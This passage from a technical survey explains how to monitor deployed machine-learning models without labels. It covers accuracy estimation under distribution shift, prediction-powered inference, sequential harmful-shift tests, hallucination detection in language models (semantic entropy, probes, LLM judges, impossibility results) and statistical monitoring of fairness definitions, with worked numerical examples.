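Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on the five image collections they had used to compare detectors. They trained a network on each collection and fed it simulated streams in which they replaced familiar images with shifted ones at rates from 0 to 1. They had the labels, so they could compare the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. As a baseline, they reported the accuracy on familiar validation data regardless of what the stream contained.

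The paper gives different ranges for the error. In the abstract, errors typically fall between 0.01 and 0.1. The introduction gives average errors of 0.02 to 0.1, and the conclusion gives averages "typically ranging upwards of 0.1", which would normally mean more than 0.1 but here probably means up to 0.1. An estimate that is off by 0.1 can still reveal a drop in accuracy from 0.87 to 0.31, but it is far too imprecise for checking whether a network misses at most 5% of polyps.

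The method's errors were often at least ten times smaller than the baseline's when shifts were frequent, but usually no smaller when shifts were rare. The wildlife example suggests why. If 5% of the images are shifted, ordinary validation overstates the accuracy by about 0.03, since 0.05 × (0.87 − 0.31) = 0.028. The random error of the corrected estimate is about as large in a window of 100 images. A hospital whose equipment rarely changes would therefore gain little from the method in normal operation, although it might still want the estimate in case something did change.

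Errors were larger where the shifted datasets differed in difficulty. The Office-Home network's accuracy was 0.39 on familiar validation images, 0.30 on product images and only 0.11 on clip art. If engineers calibrate the tree on clip art and the stream then contains only product images, the estimate is about 0.11, which is 0.19 too low. The baseline would be only 0.09 too high. The method does much better on the wildlife collection because accuracy was 0.31 on both of its shifted sets. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest splitting the "shifted" branch into several levels of expected accuracy, but leave this for future work.

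They also tested streams that arrived in batches of 8 to 64 images. Larger batches made the detectors more accurate, but the error of the final estimate fell consistently only for the wildlife images and NICO++, and it rose for Office-Home. Each batch in these tests contained either only familiar images or only shifted ones. That is reasonable for video, where neighbouring frames share the same conditions, but a cloud service may receive images from many users at once. The errors were much larger with mixed batches, and checking images one at a time worked better than nearly every larger batch size.

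Some features of the design make the results harder to apply. For each collection, the group used whichever detector had performed best on it, and an engineer who can't test on the right kind of shift may choose a worse one. A batch counts as correct if its accuracy is no lower than that of the worst 1% of familiar batches, so "accuracy" means something different for batches than for single images. The main error curves average over all batch sizes, so they mix errors about single images with errors about whole batches. The group compared its method only with ordinary validation, although other ways of estimating accuracy without labels already existed.

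### Average thresholded confidence

A well-known alternative needs neither a shift detector nor labelled examples of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call it *average thresholded confidence*. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on labelled familiar data. Record its error rate and a confidence score for each input, such as the maximum softmax probability.
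2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these inputs with scores below it equals the error rate.
3. Run the network on the unlabelled stream. The share of inputs with scores below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the network is wrong on two of ten familiar images, and its three lowest confidence scores on those images are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 leaves two images below it, the same as the number of errors, so an engineer might choose 0.70. If 40 of the next 100 unlabelled images score below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

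The two images below the threshold don't have to be the two that the network got wrong. One of the errors might have had a confidence of 0.95. The method needs only the totals to match, as a short calculation makes clear:

estimated error − true error = *P*(right, below threshold) − *P*(wrong, above threshold)

On the familiar data, the chosen threshold makes the number of correct answers with confidence below it equal to the number of wrong answers with confidence above it. The estimate stays accurate on new data if these numbers remain equal. If a shift in the data mainly produces wrong answers with confidence above the threshold, the method will underestimate the number of errors.

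Garg and colleagues compared their method with several others. One averages the network's confidence, and another trains a second network and counts how often the two disagree. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of their tests. The scores are based on entropy, calculated after an adjustment on familiar data that brings the network's confidence closer to its accuracy.

| Images | Average confidence | Disagreement | Average thresholded confidence |
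|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | **0.8** |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 6.3 | **4.9** |
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | **3.9** |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | **4.2** |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | **11.4** |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | **18.3** |

In the tests with new subgroups, a network might learn a broad class of animals from some species and then have to classify other species of the same class. Thresholded confidence was still the best method, but an error of 11 or 18 points would mislead anyone deciding whether to keep a system running.

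Engineers also have to choose a confidence score. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that the estimate depends only on how the score ranks predictions. With two classes, nearly all common scores, including entropy and the maximum softmax probability, produce the same ranking and therefore the same estimate. With three classes, the rankings can differ. For example, the outputs (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same maximum, but their sums of squares are 0.38 and 0.50. In tests on text classification, Maaz and colleagues found small differences between scores and recommended the maximum softmax probability. In Garg and colleagues' image tests, entropy usually did slightly better.

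A related measurement on data collected over time is less encouraging. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) followed a classifier trained once on January data from the messaging service Telegram. It monitored the classifier without labels by averaging one minus the maximum softmax probability, which should rise as the network becomes less certain. From January to March, this average rose from 0.212 to 0.247, while the true error rose from 13% to 28%. By May the error had reached 35%, but the average had fallen to 0.242. Someone watching only the monitor would have concluded that the decline in accuracy had stopped in March.

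### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Better scores can't remove this problem completely, because the same inputs are compatible with different sets of labels. For example, a network might diagnose a disease whenever a scan shows a dark spot. Half of the patients in the hospital that supplied the training data have the disease. The spot appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it. Of 1,000 patients at this hospital, 600 would have a spot and the network would diagnose 800 correctly.

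At a second hospital, 840 of 1,000 patients have a spot. This could be because the disease is more common there. If 900 patients have it, and spots are as common as before within both the sick and healthy groups, the network is right about 880 patients. Or spots may be more common for another reason, such as age, while the chance of disease for a given scan is the same as before. Then 75% of the patients with a spot have the disease, 87.5% of those without a spot are healthy, and the network is right about only 770 patients.

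The scans, the network's outputs and its confidence are the same in both cases. A method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both, so in at least one of them it will be wrong by 5.5 percentage points or more. Collecting more scans won't help, because the uncertainty is about the labels.

Garg and colleagues proved the general result. Even with complete knowledge of the familiar data and of the new inputs, engineers can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for each new input. So no single method can work for every kind of shift. The first explanation for the second hospital is what statisticians call *label shift*, where the labels change in frequency but inputs with a given label look the same. The other is *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but their relation to the labels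 does not. Engineers could calculate the accuracy under either assumption, but they can't tell from the scans which one is true.

Label-free estimates can still be useful despite this result, but their accuracy in past tests will carry over only if the shifts in those tests resemble the ones that the system will meet. The event tree relies on new data being a mixture of familiar and calibration data. Thresholded confidence relies on mistakes above the confidence threshold staying as numerous as correct answers below it.

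The worst case for a monitor is a change in the labels with no change in the inputs. A recession, for example, might make a bank's applicants default more often even though their completed forms look the same as last year's. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that any statistic computed from the forms will then behave exactly as before. The monitor would raise no alarm as long as only repayments changed.

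*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends this limit from accuracy to *prediction sets*, which list several plausible labels when a network is unsure. The set must contain the right label with a chosen probability, say 90%, for each class separately. A network that meets this target only on average can still fail repeatedly on a rare disease.

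The proof compares two environments with identical inputs. Some unusual-looking inputs belong to a particular class in only one of them. A rule that never sees new labels has to add that class to the sets for those inputs in both environments, or it will miss the class where it is correct. In the other environment, the addition makes the sets larger than necessary. So without labels, engineers can guarantee the 90%, for instance by listing every class each time, but they can't also guarantee that the sets are as small as possible.

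Han and colleagues show how to use labels from the new environment to set a separate threshold for each class. For ten classes, a 90% target and 90% confidence in the result, their formula needs at least 51 labelled examples per class to give a finite threshold. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds requires roughly four times as many labels. The researchers stress that their theorem applies to unrestricted shifts, and that guarantees without labels remain possible when engineers can justify a narrower assumption about the shift.

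### A few labels

Labelling even a small random sample of the stream changes the situation, because the labels show directly how wrong the surrogate is. *Prediction-powered inference*, a technique from 2023, combines such a sample with a much larger number of unlabelled inputs:

estimated error = *e*_L + *η* · (*s*_U − *s*_L)

Here *e*_L is the true error rate on the labelled sample, *s*_L is the surrogate's estimate of the error rate on the same sample, and *s*_U is its estimate on the unlabelled inputs. The weight *η* sets how much the surrogate's estimates contribute.

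Suppose a surrogate estimates that a network is wrong on 15% of 10,000 unlabelled frames. A clinician labels another 200 frames, chosen at random from the same stream, and finds 40 errors, or 20%. The surrogate predicted 28 errors, or 14%, on those 200 frames. With *η* = 1, the combined estimate is 20% + (15% − 14%), or 21%. The surrogate's estimate was six points too low on the labelled frames, and the formula removes this bias even if its cause is unknown.

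The surrogate still makes the estimate more precise. If 24 of its 28 predicted errors were real, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the labels alone. The hospital would need about 320 labels to get the same precision without the surrogate.

If the surrogate is unrelated to the real errors, giving it a weight *η* of 1 makes the estimate less precise than using the labels alone, which is equivalent to setting *η* to 0. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts *η* continually, using only data from earlier time steps. This restriction keeps the estimate correct on average for any surrogate and any kind of shift, including a change in the labels alone.

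The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the stream, so reviewing only the alarms is not enough. The labels also have to be recent, because a sample from last winter can't show whether the same scans should be labelled differently this summer.

Even fresh labels can't restore the accuracy a system has lost. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough to meet a target for the share of correct answers. In one test, the outcomes changed while the inputs stayed the same. When the change was small (5% severity), new labels brought the share of correct answers back to 0.913, but the system then answered only about half as many inputs. At 10% severity, it stopped answering altogether.

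### Testing for harm as the data arrive

Engineers often want to know whether accuracy has fallen far enough to stop the system or retrain the network. Testing for distribution shift isn't enough to determine this, because the shift may be harmless. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes one such test, which is fast and needs no labels. It calculates what share of familiar inputs should exceed each of several confidence thresholds, and raises an alarm when the share in a window of new inputs is lower.

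Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of raising at least one within 30 days if the days are independent. A *sequential test* limits the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. It calculates a lower bound, valid at all times simultaneously, on the average error so far. It raises an alarm only when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the network's normal error plus a tolerance.

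Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) published a test of this kind that requires labels for the incoming data. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replaced the labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. They used labelled familiar data to find a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones, then monitored how often the predicted error exceeded it. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate, because it only needs to rank most inputs correctly. In their tests, such models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet usually no more than a quarter of their flags on the shifted data were wrong, although the share reached 40% for some shifts.

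The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that inputs the second model flags by mistake don't become more common in use than they were in the familiar data. Nobody can check this without labels. A new camera that makes images look difficult without affecting the predictions could violate this assumption. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that it always holds, but they report only small violations in realistic settings. Even when it holds, the method can miss failures. If the relation between inputs and labels changes while the inputs stay the same, the second model's predictions won't change.

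Zhang and colleagues avoid this assumption by using prediction-powered inference within the sequential test. In their experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs arrived at each time step. On CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, the true average error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their test raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the labels did so at about step 800. A label-free method from 2025 raised no alarm in the period they examined. On a question-answering task for a language model, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the first two tests raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively.

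Unlabelled data modestly shortened the delay between the error becoming too high and the alarm, by 20% in the image test and 12% in the language test. Stronger models for guessing the missing labels helped further. In the language test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The image test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high if an alarm means replacing the network. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

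Part of the delay comes from averaging over the system's entire history. Suppose a network has had an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps, the tolerance is five percentage points, and the error rate jumps to 30%. The running average then takes 334 steps to exceed 15%, even if every label is available. Zhang and colleagues chose the running average to detect lasting deterioration, and they mention other sequential tests that track the current error instead. An engineer who expects abrupt failures, such as a broken camera, would need one of those tests.

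## Correctness of generated text

Most of the networks discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes or estimate a few numbers. A language model instead generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the softmax at each step covers only the possible next tokens. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

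*P*(*s* | *x*) = Π *P*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

The probability a model assigns to a generated answer is the probability of one exact wording. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it generates "Canberra" with a probability of 0.40, "It's Canberra" with 0.35 and "The capital is Canberra" with 0.25. The entropy over these wordings is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, so a monitor that used it would treat the model as very uncertain even though all three answers mean the same thing. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

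Longer texts can mix true and false claims. For example, a biography might give the right birthplace but the wrong employer. Judging such a text as a whole would mean either rejecting correct claims or accepting false ones, so a monitor has to check each claim separately.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by measuring entropy over meanings. They wanted to detect what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate them. For example, a model might name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one run and a different target in the next. The method has three steps:

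1. Generate several answers to the same question, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, meaning that whenever one is true, so is the other. A second language model decides this, taking the question into account.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups: SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*).

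In the simplest version, *P*(*c*) is the share of the answers that fall into group *c*, so an engineer needs only the text of the answers. If ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the calculation is

SE = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings give log 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether that meaning is right or wrong.

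Semantic entropy therefore measures how much a model's answers agree with one another. It gives each question a single score rather than scoring each answer. In the example, the score is 0.80 whether the user sees one of the seven matching answers or the one that matches no other.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biomedicine and school mathematics. GPT-4 labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal values.

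The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. Asked when a broadcaster had launched its digital service, the model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these in separate groups and so measured uncertainty where there was none.

For biographies, the group used GPT-4 to split each text into claims and to write six questions for each claim that the claim could answer. The model then generated three new answers to every question, and the claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, 45 of them false, this method worked better than two simpler checks. However, it requires 18 extra answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole test.

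*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a more direct version for single claims. It generates 25 new answers to the original prompt, classifies each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and computes the entropy of these three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so an engineer would also have to check which group is largest.

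### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. But they argue that arbitrary errors were a main source of wrong answers, since semantic entropy did better than methods that can detect errors of any kind. This inference is reasonable for the models they tested, but it may not hold for later ones.

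*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further answers all mean the same. In a comparison of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, arbitrary errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on test sets where every error was self-consistent, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 where the errors varied. This drop is expected almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for agreement between answers. More worryingly, other methods also did worse. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's internal values, scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others.

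A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues ran a second model over the first model's answers and added a probe on the second model's internal values. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

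Newer models show the same weakness. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) measured semantic entropy on answers from GPT-5.4 and found an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the wrongly answered questions had all their sampled answers in one group, so their entropy was zero.

The method of grouping may explain part of this. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose encodings were similar enough, rather than testing for entailment, and two summaries that differ only in one figure can have very similar encodings. On their financial summaries, a variant that used the degrees of similarity without forming groups reached 0.75, while the standard version reached 0.49. The sets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

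Rewording the question might expose some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right under an equivalent phrasing from those that recur across phrasings. It calls the recurring kind "confabulation", which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.

### Estimates from internal values

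Generating ten answers to check one takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal values, which works even before the model has generated a word. On unfamiliar tasks, these probes predicted errors better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, but they did worse on familiar tasks. An error that the model always repeats has zero semantic entropy, so even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would not detect it.

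Some scores used to detect unfamiliar images can also help detect wrong answers in generated text. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a model's internal values lie closer to the boundaries between possible next tokens when its answer is wrong than when it is correct.

For long texts, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe that scores every token during generation:

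*p*ᵢ = *σ*(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of internal values at token *i*, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *σ* converts the result into a probability. The calculation takes almost no extra compute. The task covers only *entities* such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. On long answers from Llama 3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when training also included small additions to the model itself. A version of semantic entropy for long texts reached 0.71.

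These figures depend on labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, which had access to web search. A human annotator agreed with its labels for 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test, it found 729 of 904 deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The AUROC therefore measures how well the probe reproduces imperfect labels, and the probe's actual accuracy could be different.

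When confidence scores separate right from wrong answers imperfectly, withholding low-confidence answers to reduce errors can also discard many correct ones. This can happen even if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model that gave wrong answers 25% of the time. Reducing this to 5% by withholding the less confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

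### Checking claims against sources

A monitor can also compare claims with outside evidence. Obeso and colleagues describe two established systems, SAFE and FActScore, which split a text into single claims, search for evidence on each, and use a model to assess the claim against that evidence. The last step is often an entailment check. Such a check determines whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither (*HalluScan*, 2026).

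This measures whether sources support a claim, which can differ from whether the claim is true, because a source may be wrong or out of date, or the search may have missed the right page. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated when Claude found too little information about it. This cautious rule penalises true statements about obscure subjects.

A checker with the measured error rates would find 81% of false entities and wrongly flag 15.8% of true ones. In a text with 20 entities, two of them false, it would flag on average about 1.6 false entities and 2.8 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be mistaken.

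The similarity between an answer and its source is a poor measure of whether the source supports the answer, although it takes fewer resources to compute. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), detectors that compared encodings had a false alarm rate of 0% on one collection and 100% on HaluEval, which contains errors made by ChatGPT. Of those errors, 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the source. For example, an answer that attributes a statement to the wrong person uses almost the same words as the source.

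*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that every detector it tested did worse when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters. Full claim checking is slow because a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls, so it is better suited to checking a report before publication than to live conversation.

### A second model as judge

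Engineers can also use another language model to judge whether an answer is correct. If they supply a reference answer, the judge measures agreement with that reference, which is how Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4. A system in use usually has no reference answer, so the verdict then depends only on what the judge learned in training. *HalluScan* points out that the judge is also prone to hallucination. If both models have learned the same misconception, the judge will probably mark it as correct.

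*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared GPT-4o mini as a judge with three human annotators on 200 answers. The judge flagged 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but the annotators had accepted 26% of the answers it flagged. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with a reference answer, flagged just as many wrong answers, but the annotators had accepted 60% of the answers it flagged. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so these error rates may not apply to ordinary answers.

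Such mistakes matter for monitors because researchers use ROUGE and judges to label the monitors' test data. On one set of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 with ROUGE labels and 0.73 with the judge's labels. The AUROC of perplexity, which is high when a model gave its own tokens low probabilities, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The paper also found that answer length often predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy. Because ROUGE is sensitive to length, a detector can score well on ROUGE labels by tracking length alone.

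Labels from a judge can introduce a similar bias. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that detectors based on language models appeared more accurate when tested against labels from a language model than against clean labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that LLM judges remain inaccurate even after engineers improve their instructions or train them on human labels. The share of a model's answers that a judge approves is therefore a biased estimate of the model's accuracy. For example, if a judge approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it will approve 69% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time. The same bias affects tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers.

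Engineers can apply the same Rogan–Gladen correction as for shift detectors, using a sample of human-labelled answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which answers to label to narrow the interval.

### Is automatic detection possible in principle?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether any program could detect hallucinations, even with unlimited time and computing power. In their theory, *K* is the set of all true statements and *G* is the set of statements a language model can generate. The detector has a possibly infinite list of candidates for *K* but doesn't know which is correct. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether any given statement belongs to *G*. It must decide whether *G* contains anything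 outside *K*, and it succeeds if its verdict is always correct from some point onwards.

They proved that this is possible only if a program could also work out *K* itself from true examples, which earlier research had shown to be impossible for most lists of candidates. Suppose, for example, that the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true ones are either all the numbers or only those up to some limit. The language model generates every number. The detector receives 1 repeatedly, so it must eventually report a hallucination, because 1 could be the only true statement. Then it receives 2 repeatedly and, for the same reason, must eventually report a hallucination again. If this continues through all the numbers, every number is true, and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. True examples alone don't let the detector distinguish a false statement from a true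 one it hasn't seen yet.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, which appears to be mistaken, though the theorem itself is unaffected. They state that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But a program can compute the largest number that divides every example so far. Once the smallest number in the true candidate has appeared, this divisor identifies that candidate, and the program can then check *G* against it.

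Their second theorem shows that detection becomes possible for every such list of candidates if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector only has to check whether *G* contains any of the false statements it has received, because any falsehood the language model can generate will eventually appear among the examples. This supports training detectors on labelled errors, but the program in the proof only looks statements up, and there is no limit on how long it may have to wait for such a falsehood to appear.

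Both theorems concern a language model as a whole. Today's models are already known to generate falsehoods sometimes, so a monitor has to find out which answers are false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, what happens if some labels are wrong, and whether a program could detect that the proportion of hallucinations exceeds a limit. Working in a closely related theory, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) have since shown in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that, for any error rate above zero, there are collections of languages that a program can generate with errors at that rate but no lower. Their results are about generating text, so it remains open whether a program could detect that the rate exceeds a limit.

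Another argument is that using a second model as a checker cannot remove every error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that for any list of models a program can enumerate, someone can construct inputs on which each model fails. The checker is also a model, so it too will fail on some inputs. The theorem does not establish how common such inputs are. Even if there are infinitely many, they could be a tiny share of the questions people ask, and a checker could still catch most of the first model's mistakes.

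According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Kalai and Vempala showed in 2024 that a calibrated model must hallucinate at least as often as the fraction of facts it saw exactly once in training. This limits the model that generates the text, but a monitor with access to a reliable database could look up those facts and catch the errors.

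## Fairness

Fairness concerns how a system treats people in comparison with one another, so a monitor usually can't find a violation in a single case. The engineer also has to decide what to compare, which is often contested. Suppose a bank uses a network to predict which loan applicants will repay, and lends to those with a positive prediction. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B. Under four common definitions of fairness, a monitor would check different things:

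| Definition | What should be equal | What the monitor has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of each group that gets a loan | Decisions and group membership |
| Equalised odds | The share that gets a loan among those who would repay, and the share among those who would not | Decisions, group membership and everyone's true outcome |
| Predictive parity | The share that repays among those who get a loan | Group membership and the outcomes of those who got a loan |
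| Individual fairness | The decisions for any two similar applicants | Decisions and a measure of similarity |

The bank can check demographic parity on the day it makes its decisions. It can check predictive parity only once the loans fall due, but it will then have all the outcomes it needs, because the definition covers only people who got a loan. Equalised odds also depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which the bank never finds out. The same is true of *equal opportunity*, a weaker version that compares only the applicants who would repay.

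Exact equality is rare, so engineers allow a small gap *ε*. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, write demographic parity as

|*P*(loan | group A) − *P*(loan | group B)| ≤ *ε*.

Dividing the two rates instead of subtracting them gives the *disparate impact*, which can suggest a different conclusion from the difference. If the bank approves 4% of one group and 2% of the other, the difference is only two percentage points, but people in the first group are twice as likely to get a loan.

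### Why no single number is the violation

The definitions can also contradict each other. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a short proof of this in 2017, in a study of tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. It uses four quantities for each group:

- the *base rate* *p*, the share of people for whom the predicted event happens;
- the *positive predictive value* PPV, the share of positive predictions that are right;
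- the *false negative rate* FNR, the share of events that the system fails to predict;
- the *false positive rate* FPR, the share of people without the event for whom the system predicts it anyway.

The system correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − *p*, the share of people without the event, gives

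FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 2,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People with the event | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
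| People without the event | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of the group flagged | 43.8% | 17.5% |

A monitor for predictive parity would detect no gap in this system. A monitor for equalised odds would detect a gap of 13 percentage points in the false positive rates, and one for demographic parity would detect a gap of 26 points. Closing one of these gaps can create another. Raising group B's false positive rate to 17.5% without changing its false negative rate would mean wrongly flagging another 210 people, and would lower the PPV for group B to 50%.

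For any system that catches some events, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or there are no false positives. A monitor therefore can't measure a neutral "amount of unfairness". Baumeister and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending in the United States. Its true and false positive rates differed greatly between Black and White Americans, which violates equalised odds. The identity doesn't settle whether equalised odds was the right requirement for COMPAS, so somebody has to choose the requirement before an engineer can build the monitor.

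### Estimating a gap from a stream of decisions

A monitor can calculate the exact demographic parity gap in past decisions by counting. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that this needs no assumptions about how the system works. But people usually want to know whether the system tends to favour one group, and past decisions are only a sample of its behaviour.

Inferring a system's tendency from a sample of its decisions requires an assumption. A system that has rejected everyone so far might keep doing so, or it might approve everyone from tomorrow, and its record up to today would be the same. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi et al., 2025) assumes that the probabilities behind the decisions are unknown to the monitor but stay fixed. After each decision, the monitor computes an interval that contains the true gap with a chosen probability.

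The simplest way to calculate such an interval is Hoeffding's bound. If *n* independent yes-or-no decisions give an observed approval rate *r̂*, then with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* the true rate *r* satisfies

|*r̂* − *r*| ≤ √(log(2/*δ*) / 2*n*).

Estimating each group's rate to within 0.025 is enough to estimate the gap between two groups to within 0.05. For 95% confidence overall, each group can have a *δ* of 0.025. Solving for *n* gives log(80)/(2 × 0.025²), or about 3,500 decisions per group. This figure is cautious. The usual normal approximation gives only about 770, but Hoeffding's bound is guaranteed for every *n* and every approval rate.

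Small groups are the main difficulty. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the bank needs 70,000 applicants to get 3,500 from group B. Equal opportunity compares only applicants who would repay, so if half of group B would repay, the bank needs 140,000 applicants to monitor it. The bank would also have to know which applicants would repay.

The interval also determines whether an observed gap is conclusive. Suppose the bank tolerates a gap of up to 0.10, and the observed gap is accurate to within 0.05. An observed gap of 0.17 is a violation. An observed gap of 0.08 is inconclusive, because the true gap could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.13.

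Henzinger and colleagues offer two kinds of guarantee. With a *pointwise* guarantee, the interval is correct with 95% probability at any given moment. With a *uniform* guarantee, there is a 95% probability that every interval the monitor ever produces is correct. Like a sequential test, a uniform monitor suits anyone who watches continuously and acts on the first alarm. They prove that a pointwise monitor based on Hoeffding's bound is certain to produce a wrong interval eventually if it monitors a fair coin forever. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all future moments, with less for later ones. In the bank example, this raises the requirement from 3,500 to nearly 20,000 decisions per group, although tighter methods exist. In tests on bank loans and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond to compute.

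### Monitoring from outside

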